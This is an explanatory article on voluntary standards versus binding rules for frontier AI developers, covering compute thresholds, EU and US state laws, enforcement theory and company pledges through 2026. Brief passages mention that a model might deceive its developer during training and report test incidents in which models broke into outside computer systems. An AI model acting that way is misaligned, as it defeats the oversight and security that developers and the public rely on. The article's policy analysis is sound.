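# Voluntary standards and compulsory regulation of general-purpose AI models

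## General-purpose AI models and who can make rules for them

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. Familiar examples are the models behind chatbots and coding agents. Governments can try to influence how companies make these models by asking them to follow standards and keep promises, or by passing laws that compel them to act. As of December 2026, the United States has no federal statute that requires safety tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Several US states and the European Union have binding rules for companies that train such models, though New York's do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

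### What makes a model general-purpose

Most AI models do one kind of job. A weather model, for example, can forecast weather but can't draft a contract. The EU's 2024 AI Act uses the term "general-purpose" only for a model that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier developers, uses the term "foundation model" for nearly the same thing. The statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks.

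Neither definition settles the hard cases, so the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published worked examples in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the guidelines, a model that writes text and took 10²⁴ computing operations to train probably counts as general-purpose, but a model that took as much computing and can only play chess, transcribe speech or simulate the weather does not.

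Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a memo for policymakers, applies the term "frontier" to whichever models represent the state of the art at the time. This is awkward for legislators, because the state of the art changes every few months, while a number in a statute stays the same until they amend it.

### Developers, products and uses

The company that trains a model is its developer. Other companies build products on the model, such as a customer-service assistant for a bank or a program that sorts job applications. A company that uses such a product is usually called a deployer, but statutes are not consistent. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a frontier model by making it available to a third party.

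A company can also train somebody else's model further. This rarely makes the company a developer (a "provider", in the Act's terms) under the AI Act. Under the European Commission's threshold, it takes on a developer's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the products built on them, which it calls AI systems. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the rules for systems depend on the context of use, while the rules for models apply however the model is used. For the program that sorts job applications, a rule aimed at the use would govern how the vendor and the employer treat applicants. A rule aimed at the developer would govern how the model's maker tested, secured and documented the model, even if no employer ever used it.

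People disagree about whether rules should target models or their uses. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), supporters of use-based rules want developers to be free to experiment, while supporters of model-based rules want a few developers to handle compliance so that everyone else can use the technology freely. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that use-based rules spare developers as much as they seem to, since a hospital or bank facing high compliance costs may not adopt AI, and the developer then loses a customer. They also think such rules may miss the risks most distinctive of frontier AI. This seems right for at least some dangers, because a model can be stolen from the developer's servers, or deceive its developer during training, before there is any product to regulate.

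Regulating only the downstream companies also carries a theoretical risk. In an article for Fast Company Middle East, a co-author of Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari describes their game-theoretic model of one developer and one company that adapts its model for a market. Each chooses how much to spend on safety and on performance, and a regulator can set a minimum safety level for either or both. Weak safety rules that bind only the downstream company can backfire because the developer changes its own choices in response. The result is a warning about incentives, and the researchers say they were not measuring any existing law.

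### Training compute and other ways to decide who must comply

A law aimed at frontier developers needs a test to identify them. The most common test is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a simplified example in which one Nvidia A100 chip, running at 312 trillion operations per second for a week, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, a developer would need around 53,000 chips running for a week to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for the EU's strictest model rules, and ten times as many to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶.

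| Rule | Test | What the test identifies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the Commission's guidelines | More than 10²³ operations, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | A general-purpose model, with exceptions both ways |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | A general-purpose model presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | A frontier model |
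| California SB 53 | A frontier developer with over $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates | A large frontier developer, with extra duties |
| US Executive Order 14409 | A classified benchmark of cyber capability | A "covered frontier model", for voluntary review |

Heim and Koessler give mostly practical reasons for basing thresholds on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. A company can estimate the number before it starts training, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold doesn't affect small companies. Heim and Koessler concede that capability tests measure danger better, but say such tests are harder to carry out and come too late to serve as a first alarm. They would therefore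 use compute only to select models for closer examination, and choose safeguards based on that examination.

That was a good argument in May 2024, but part of it has since weakened. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better the longer it works. Its performance depends partly on the computing it uses while running, which a count of training operations leaves out. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the smaller o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing compute thresholds and found that none imposed any duty based on computing at the time of use. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to build a frontier model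 while staying under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

Counting the operations is also difficult, because it is unclear whether to include failed training runs or the computing that generates artificial training data. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the first and largest phase, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to it. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan were reporting industry estimates that post-training took 10 to 20% of the total. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a recital of the AI Act also mentions artificial data, so the same model can have a different official total under each law.

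The threshold can also catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were about to cross it, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. The o1-mini case is probably the most damaging of these objections, because regulators can exempt a harmless model after a closer look but never examine a dangerous one that falls below the threshold.

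An alternative test is a developer's revenue or research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor this kind of test because these figures keep their meaning when training methods change, and because it lets the law cover everything a developer does, including how it protects its research secrets. Such a test would miss a small company with a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged this in the findings of SB 53, stating that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in the future and may then require more legislation.

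Tested capability is the criterion closest to what legislators are worried about. Executive Order 14409, a June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity, uses it, but the benchmark is secret, so outsiders cannot see where the threshold is. A general capability test can also miss specialised models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly overall. The EU combines compute with other criteria. A model above the compute threshold is presumed to qualify, and the Commission can also designate a model below it based on its capabilities, its number of users or the tools it can operate.

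### One model from training to release

Suppose a US company with more than $500 million in revenue plans to train a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and sell it in California and Europe.

The company's first duties begin before the model exists. It should estimate its compute before the training run starts, and it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations. It may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but it must prove this and cannot rely on promises of good safeguards. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a model that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations. Because this company is large, it must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them.

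A company's own staff usually get a working model first, perhaps to write code or run experiments. A rule that applied only at release would miss this period. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The AI Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, but the Commission interprets some duties as applying during that phase, including the duty to assess systemic risks that stem from development.

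Testing overlaps with internal use. The developer runs its own tests, and may hire outside evaluators or give a government access before release. Executive Order 14409 asks companies to let the government examine a covered model for 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A licensing rule would also apply at this stage, because the company could not release the model until an authority approved it.

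When a company releases a model, California requires it to publish a report summarizing the model's risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played in them. The EU requires a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data, and technical documentation for regulators and companies that build on the model. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and safeguards become much harder to add later. The Commission therefore expects developers of open models with systemic risk to do their risk work before release.

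California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but its general rule is to report without "undue delay" rather than within a fixed number of days.

### Who makes the rules

Standards bodies write technical specifications that companies follow by choice unless a law or contract requires them to. The main US body for AI is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with developers. NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements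 did not provide for public transparency or include every frontier company.

Companies write rules for themselves, mainly safety frameworks, which the leading developers published before any law required them to. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to make years of such voluntary commitments enforceable by the public.

The US president can direct federal agencies by executive order, using powers the president already has. A successor can rescind such an order, as President Trump did with President Biden's main AI order, number 14110, on his first day back in office in January 2025. Agencies can still use their existing powers to constrain AI developers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said in an August policy brief (ARI, 2026) that the administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria.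 Recent federal documents also use "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, not AI beyond human ability, following an order of 29 September that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

Congress could require tests of every frontier model in the country but has not. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills as of 4 December, none of which had become law.

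The states have moved faster, and three had enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks by August 2026, according to ARI. State law can also apply to companies based elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Legislatures also delegate power to agencies. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended act lets the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules and enforce them. In December 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. An order cannot repeal a state statute, so judges decide in such challenges whether federal law overrides the state's.

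In the EU, the Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, amend and adopt them. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI uses by risk, and the Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The Commission can adjust the compute threshold without new legislation, and it alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's guidelines on these rules do not bind anyone outside the Commission, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the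 Act authoritatively.

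## What makes a rule voluntary or compulsory

A developer can ignore the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, but it takes a risk in doing so, because the Commission also decides whom to investigate. The words "voluntary" and "compulsory" don't describe a case like this very well, since each of them lumps together several facts about a rule. Five questions separate those facts:

1. **Who wrote the rule?** It may be the company itself, an industry group, a standards body, an agency or a legislature, and often more than one of them had a hand in it.
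2. **Whom does it cover?** A pledge covers the companies that made it. A statute covers everyone who fits its definition, including companies that lobbied against it.
3. **Can a company leave?** Any company can escape a statute by closing down or quitting the market, so the useful test is whether it can drop the rule and carry on with the same business.
4. **Who checks compliance?** Some companies check themselves, some hire auditors, and some have to let government inspectors in.
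5. **What follows a breach?** The answer can be anything from embarrassment to a ban on releasing the model.

How compulsory a rule is depends mostly on whether a company can withdraw from it and what happens if the company breaks it. The other factors matter more to whether the rule is effective. For example, a pledge that nine developers keep does not restrict a tenth that never signed it.

The power to check and the power to punish often belong to different bodies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. It identifies 31 public bodies created specifically for AI. Only four had enforcement powers, and one of those existed only in a Kenyan bill. A government can therefore test a model and find something alarming without having the power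 to act on it.

### Hard law and soft law

Scholars of international relations use a similar scheme to compare treaties and other agreements. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) rates rules on three dimensions. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds those it covers, so that others can bring legal claims over a breach. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how much authority courts or other third parties have to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it. Hard law rates high on all three, or at least on obligation and delegation. Soft law is weaker on one or more of them.

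Obligation, precision and delegation can vary independently. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans "conspiracies in restraint of trade" but barely defines them. It is still hard law because courts have spent more than a century working out the details. Technical standards are highly precise but involve little obligation or delegation.

Obligation largely overlaps with the questions about leaving and about breaches, and delegation overlaps with the question of who checks. Precision also matters, but none of the five questions covers it. A developer that pledges to allow "appropriate" outside testing decides for itself what is appropriate, whereas a regulator or a court decides if the word is in a statute. The three dimensions leave out authorship and coverage, probably because a treaty normally binds only the states that agreed to it, while a statute can bind companies without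 their agreement.

A precise rule isn't always more demanding than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour. A sign that reads "drive slowly" may bring them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 would not slow them.

### Distinctions that are easy to miss

A binding law may require very little. The UN's climate convention of the 1990s binds its parties but lets each one consider its own priorities and circumstances before acting. Similarly, a statute could require one afternoon of outside testing, while a voluntary pledge could promise three months and let the testers stop the release. A rule's wording is also a poor guide to its legal force. Schwab and colleagues found 94 provisions that used the language of "must", most of them outside binding law.

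**Self-regulation and technical standards.** *Beyond Training* defines industry self-regulation as an arrangement in which the participating companies set the rules, and enforcement depends on reputation, contracts and pressure among the companies. A technical standard is a document that might specify how to measure whether a model helps people build weapons, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to take the measurement.

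Voluntary standards and developers' voluntary commitments are also written differently. Under the World Trade Organization's code of practice, as the US International Trade Administration describes it, standards bodies should allow 60 days for comments from interested parties in other member countries. Frontier developers' voluntary commitments have no equivalent comment rule. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the companies define the risks, choose the criteria for evaluating them and revise the commitments unilaterally.

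Disclosure duties and licensing schemes can both be compulsory. A company with a duty to disclose must publish or report something, and can then go ahead. A licensing scheme determines who may carry out an activity at all, as *AI Model Registries* (2024) explains. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) cites the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale for the underlying principle that the activity is unlawful until the applicant has proven otherwise. If the regulator is slow, a company can still release its model under a disclosure rule but has to wait under a licensing rule.

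Guidance sets out how an authority reads the law or what it would like companies to do. Companies have no formal duty to follow it, but they can still face pressure to do so. An expert on Japan told Schwab and colleagues that companies there take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", largely because ministries are also buyers. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its license. Schwab and colleagues say financial guidance has force because firms already answer to the same supervisor about everything else. They learned of these cases from interviews and expert reviews, because the documents record only legal form, so it is hard to know how common the pattern is.

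### One duty in seven forms

Suppose a fictional developer, Tamarisk, has nearly finished a frontier model. The duty is to let outside experts test the model before release, and the table states it in seven ways.

| Form of the duty | Who wrote it? | Whom does it cover? | Can Tamarisk leave? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private practice | Tamarisk | Tamarisk | Yes, without telling anyone | Its own managers | Nothing outside the company |
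| Public pledge | Tamarisk, alone or with other companies | The companies that made it | Yes, at some cost to its reputation | Journalists, researchers and customers, from what they can see | Criticism, and perhaps a claim that it misled customers |
| Pledge signed with a government | Companies and officials together | The signatories | Yes, but officials will notice | Officials, as far as Tamarisk lets them | Official displeasure, but no penalty under the pledge itself |
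| Condition of a government contract | The agency that is buying | Companies that take the contract | Yes, by giving up the contract | The agency | Loss of the contract, or damages |
| Legal duty to follow its own published plan | The legislature writes the duty and Tamarisk writes the plan | Every developer that fits the statute's definition | No, but it can revise the plan | A regulator, using the plan as the yardstick | A fine for departing from the plan |
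| Legal duty to give access | The legislature, often with details from an agency | Every developer that fits the definition | No | A regulator or testers it approves | A fine or a court order |
| License | The legislature, with conditions from an agency | Anyone who wants to release such a model | No | The licensing authority, before release | Release without a license is illegal, and the authority can revoke a license |

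Coverage changes most when a statute requires companies to follow a published plan. Before that, a rival of Tamarisk's can avoid outside testing by not signing anything. Under the statute, the rival must have a plan too.

The statute may still not lead to any tests. If Tamarisk's plan doesn't mention outside experts, a duty to follow the plan doesn't require them. The duty also gives the company a reason to promise less, since a generous promise now carries more legal risk. A legislature can limit this by listing topics that every plan must address, though a company can address a topic without promising much.

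If the testers find something bad, the authority can refuse to let Tamarisk release the model, but only under the license. Tamarisk met the duty to give access when it let the testers in, so under that duty it can release the model the next morning unless some other rule stops it.

The table is ordered roughly from the least to the most compulsory form, but a more compulsory form doesn't always put more pressure on the company. If a government contract is worth $200 million and the largest fine under the statute is $1 million, Tamarisk will probably take more care to meet the contract's terms than the statute's.

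### Enforced self-regulation

The duty to follow a published plan resembles an older idea. The criminologist Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed a system for industries such as mining and pharmaceuticals in which companies write rules and the state enforces them. It works like this:

1. The government compels each company to write rules suited to its own circumstances.
2. Citizens' groups comment on them, and an agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too lax.
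3. The company sets up its own independent inspection group. If management overrules the group, its director must tell the agency or face criminal liability.
4. Government inspectors mostly audit the inspection group instead of the whole company.
5. A breach of the company's own rules is punishable by law.

Braithwaite argued that companies are often better at inspecting themselves than governments are, but less willing. At one Australian drug plant, three inspectors from the company's headquarters came unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. But he thought that under a purely voluntary program, managers would commonly ignore recommendations that cost the company money with no early return.

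*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argues for letting the rules differ between companies, drawing on work by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. As a uniform standard gets tighter, complying costs more, while the expected penalty for ignoring it stays about the same. Some companies then stop complying, and past a certain point a tighter standard gives worse results overall. That point varies from company to company, so an agency could demand more from those that can comply cheaply.

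The safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires have some of this structure, but no agency has to approve them first. That is a large omission from Braithwaite's point of view, because approval prevents a company from writing itself an easy rule.

Even when an agency must approve a company's rules, the company can word them to evade the purpose of the law. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that they have no fully satisfactory answer to this, and expect company lawyers to spend more time on the wording than any government employee would. One remedy they suggest is a set of stringent default rules for companies that fail to write their own. They also discuss the cost of approving thousands of sets of rules. This is less of a concern for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers, but the agency would still need staff who can tell a good testing plan from a bad one, and those people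 are scarce.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite placed enforced self-regulation inside a broader theory of how regulators should behave. A regulator begins with persuasion and becomes tougher only if a company doesn't cooperate. In their example, the steps are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of a license and permanent revocation. When the company reforms, the regulator goes back to persuasion. They draw the steps as a pyramid because most of the activity should happen at the bottom.

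A separate pyramid applies to a whole industry. It starts with self-regulation. If companies abuse it, the government moves to enforced self-regulation, then to detailed rules with punishment at the regulator's discretion, and finally to detailed rules with automatic punishment.

The theory's main claim is that severe powers at the top make cooperation at the bottom more likely. This rests on the view that companies differ in their motives. Chester Bowles, who worked on US price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably comply if they believed the government would punish the cheats. Starting with punishment antagonizes willing firms, and never punishing gives the rest no reason to comply.

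Intermediate penalties matter as well. A broadcasting regulator that can punish television stations only by taking them off the air can hardly ever do so, and the stations know this. The same would presumably be true of an AI regulator that could ban a model used by millions of people but couldn't impose a fine.

The main claim has been influential, but the evidence for it is limited. A survey of 96 Australian regulatory agencies identified a group, which the researchers called "benign big guns", that had enormous powers, such as the power to take over banks, but almost never used them. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals better than others did. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, argues that the pyramid appealed to practitioners partly because it endorsed the professional autonomy they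 already wanted.

The theory gives conflicting advice for AI. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend relying heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, as it does in frontier AI. But an enforcement pyramid responds to breaches after they happen, and it depends on the regulator and the company dealing with each other repeatedly. If the first breach could cause a catastrophe, starting with persuasion afterwards would be too late. This is probably the best reason to impose some requirements, such as testing for the worst dangers, before release. The AI researcher Markus Anderljung and colleagues combined the two approaches in a proposal for frontier models. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model* (2025) summarizes the proposal as encouraging self-regulation and certification, letting regulators detect and penalize violations, and requiring licenses to develop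 or deploy frontier systems.

### What would happen to a company that said no?

Some rules are formally voluntary but hard to refuse in practice. Suppose an official asks Tamarisk to delay its model's release by a month so that an agency can test it, though no statute requires the delay. Whether the request is voluntary or compulsory depends on what would happen if Tamarisk declined, and who would make it happen.

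If Tamarisk would lose some customers by refusing, it faces commercial pressure, but the government hasn't compelled it to do anything. If it would lose the chance of a government contract, the request is a condition that it can still refuse. If officials would respond by holding up an unrelated export license or opening an investigation they would otherwise have skipped, the request works as an order.

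US courts ask a similar question when officials pressure private companies to suppress speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes the leading case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited the distributors to see what they had done. The commission could not punish anyone itself, but the Supreme Court concluded that compliance "was not voluntary", in the words of a later opinion quoted by the law firm Rieders Travis.

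In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a New York insurance regulator had allegedly told an insurer that it could avoid liability for unrelated infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, was coercion. It accepted four factors as useful guides: the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. The Court put particular weight on authority, because people feel less free to refuse an official who has direct power over them. *Vullo* is a free-speech case, so it doesn't settle whether an official may press a developer to hand over a model for testing, but the factors are still sensible evidence of whether the developer had a choice.

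The likely consequences of refusing to follow a rule show how much pressure a developer is under, but not whether it has a legal duty to comply. A developer that ignores an unenforced statute may face no consequences for years, but it has still broken the law, and the next government may enforce the statute.

Often every developer agrees to a request, and an observer cannot tell from their agreement whether they think it reasonable or are afraid to refuse. The observer then has to rely on indirect evidence, such as what other powers the officials hold over the developers and how they treated the last company that hesitated. The US review of new models under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary by its own terms, but whether it is voluntary in practice depends on what would happen to a developer that declined.

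## Company pledges and how well they have been kept

AI developers have made joint pledges to governments on three main occasions: to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. Twelve developers have also published safety frameworks, and Anthropic and OpenAI announced further steps in November 2026. None of these promises carries its own penalty for companies that break it. Researchers have tried to find out whether companies keep their promises, mostly by reading what the companies publish.

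### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more joined in September, among them Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists what they promised to do:

1. Have staff and outside experts attack their models in search of dangerous behavior, a practice called red-teaming.
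2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models from thieves and from disloyal employees.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help users recognize AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks.
6. Publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model.
7. Do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
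8. Build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer.

Some of these commitments are fairly specific. The red-teaming commitment lists dangers companies should look for, including help with biological weapons and models that can copy themselves. Others are so broad that a company could hardly break them. In the seventh, for example, companies "commit generally" to things like advancing privacy and protecting children.

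The commitments that mention particular models cover only powerful new ones, and the cutoff changed between the two rounds. In July, the cutoff was the industry frontier, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples, so a company behind the frontier could have kept releasing models that the commitments didn't cover. In September, the cutoff became the company's own most advanced model. Neither version covers a cheaper model that is weaker than its maker's flagship.

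The companies said they intend the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that nobody rescinded the commitments when President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order. California and the EU now regulate some of the same subjects, including safety tests and reports on new models, so a company could argue that its promises on those subjects have lapsed. The clause doesn't make clear whether a state or foreign law counts, whether the commitments can lapse one at a time, or who decides.

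### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the number later rose to 20, including the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms. Each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless it takes precautions, and decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. If it cannot keep the risk below the threshold, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This goes further than any other joint pledge, since keeping it could require a company to give up its next product. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its models have reached them.

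The signatories also promised to publish these plans as safety frameworks. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the idea came from documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. A framework is a set of if-then rules. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes how it will test models for that capability. It then lists the safeguards it must have in place if a model has the capability.

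The Seoul promise that outsiders can most easily check is the one to publish a framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. By that November, eight of the 20 signatories still had not published one, including all three Chinese companies.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a new pledge with executives from six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk). The pledge is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the first round in 2023, did not sign.

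Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects part of the accord to a series of disclosures that summer that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had got into outside computer systems during tests. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had also both called for AI development to slow down in mid-September, before the accord.

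The document is two pages long, and one of them holds the signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives nearly all of its contents. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they act as their makers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
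2. An internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended, and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It hears from the people who run the controls and from the auditors inside and outside the company, and sees that the company deals with what they find.

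The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

The accord is broader than the 2023 commitments in that its controls also apply during training, while the earlier promise of red-teaming applied to major public releases. This matters because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as the summer's incidents showed. The accord looks narrower on public reporting. The 2023 signatories promised public reports on their models, but the published accounts of the accord mention no duty to publish anything. They also mention no deadline.

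The external audit is probably the most valuable of the four layers, but it is weaker than it sounds. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a company with weak controls could pass as long as they worked as designed. The auditor's report also goes no further than the board, whereas Braithwaite's scheme for enforced self-regulation required the company's chief inspector to tell a government agency whenever management overruled the inspectors.

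The strength of the companies' commitment varies within the text. The signatories write that companies "should" implement the four layers, which is advice, but toward the end they write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. They also allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism for the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding". Apart from any legal claim over a broken promise, a company that did not carry out part of the agreement would face criticism and perhaps the displeasure of an administration that has other powers over it.

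Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considered it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, though it left other questions about frontier AI open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed with the approach, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

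In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others also agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles" for developing AI responsibly, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the principles after King Charles III invited the companies to a meeting in Scotland.

### Steps that companies took alone in November 2026

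Anthropic and OpenAI both announced measures on 30 November 2026. Anthropic's were already under way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment work. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

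These steps cost Anthropic money, since a delayed model starts earning later, but their effect on the world may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such a short postponement is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay and its rivals have not stopped training.

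OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. The proposal does not restrict any company until other developers accept it.

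Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it could also push developers toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Like a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would give companies a reason to improve their models in ways the limit doesn't capture.

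### Scoring companies on the 2023 commitments

The 2023 commitments have had the longest time to work, and Wang and colleagues have studied them most closely. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the White House text. They then looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had done what each indicator describes, accepting only material that the company had made public by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

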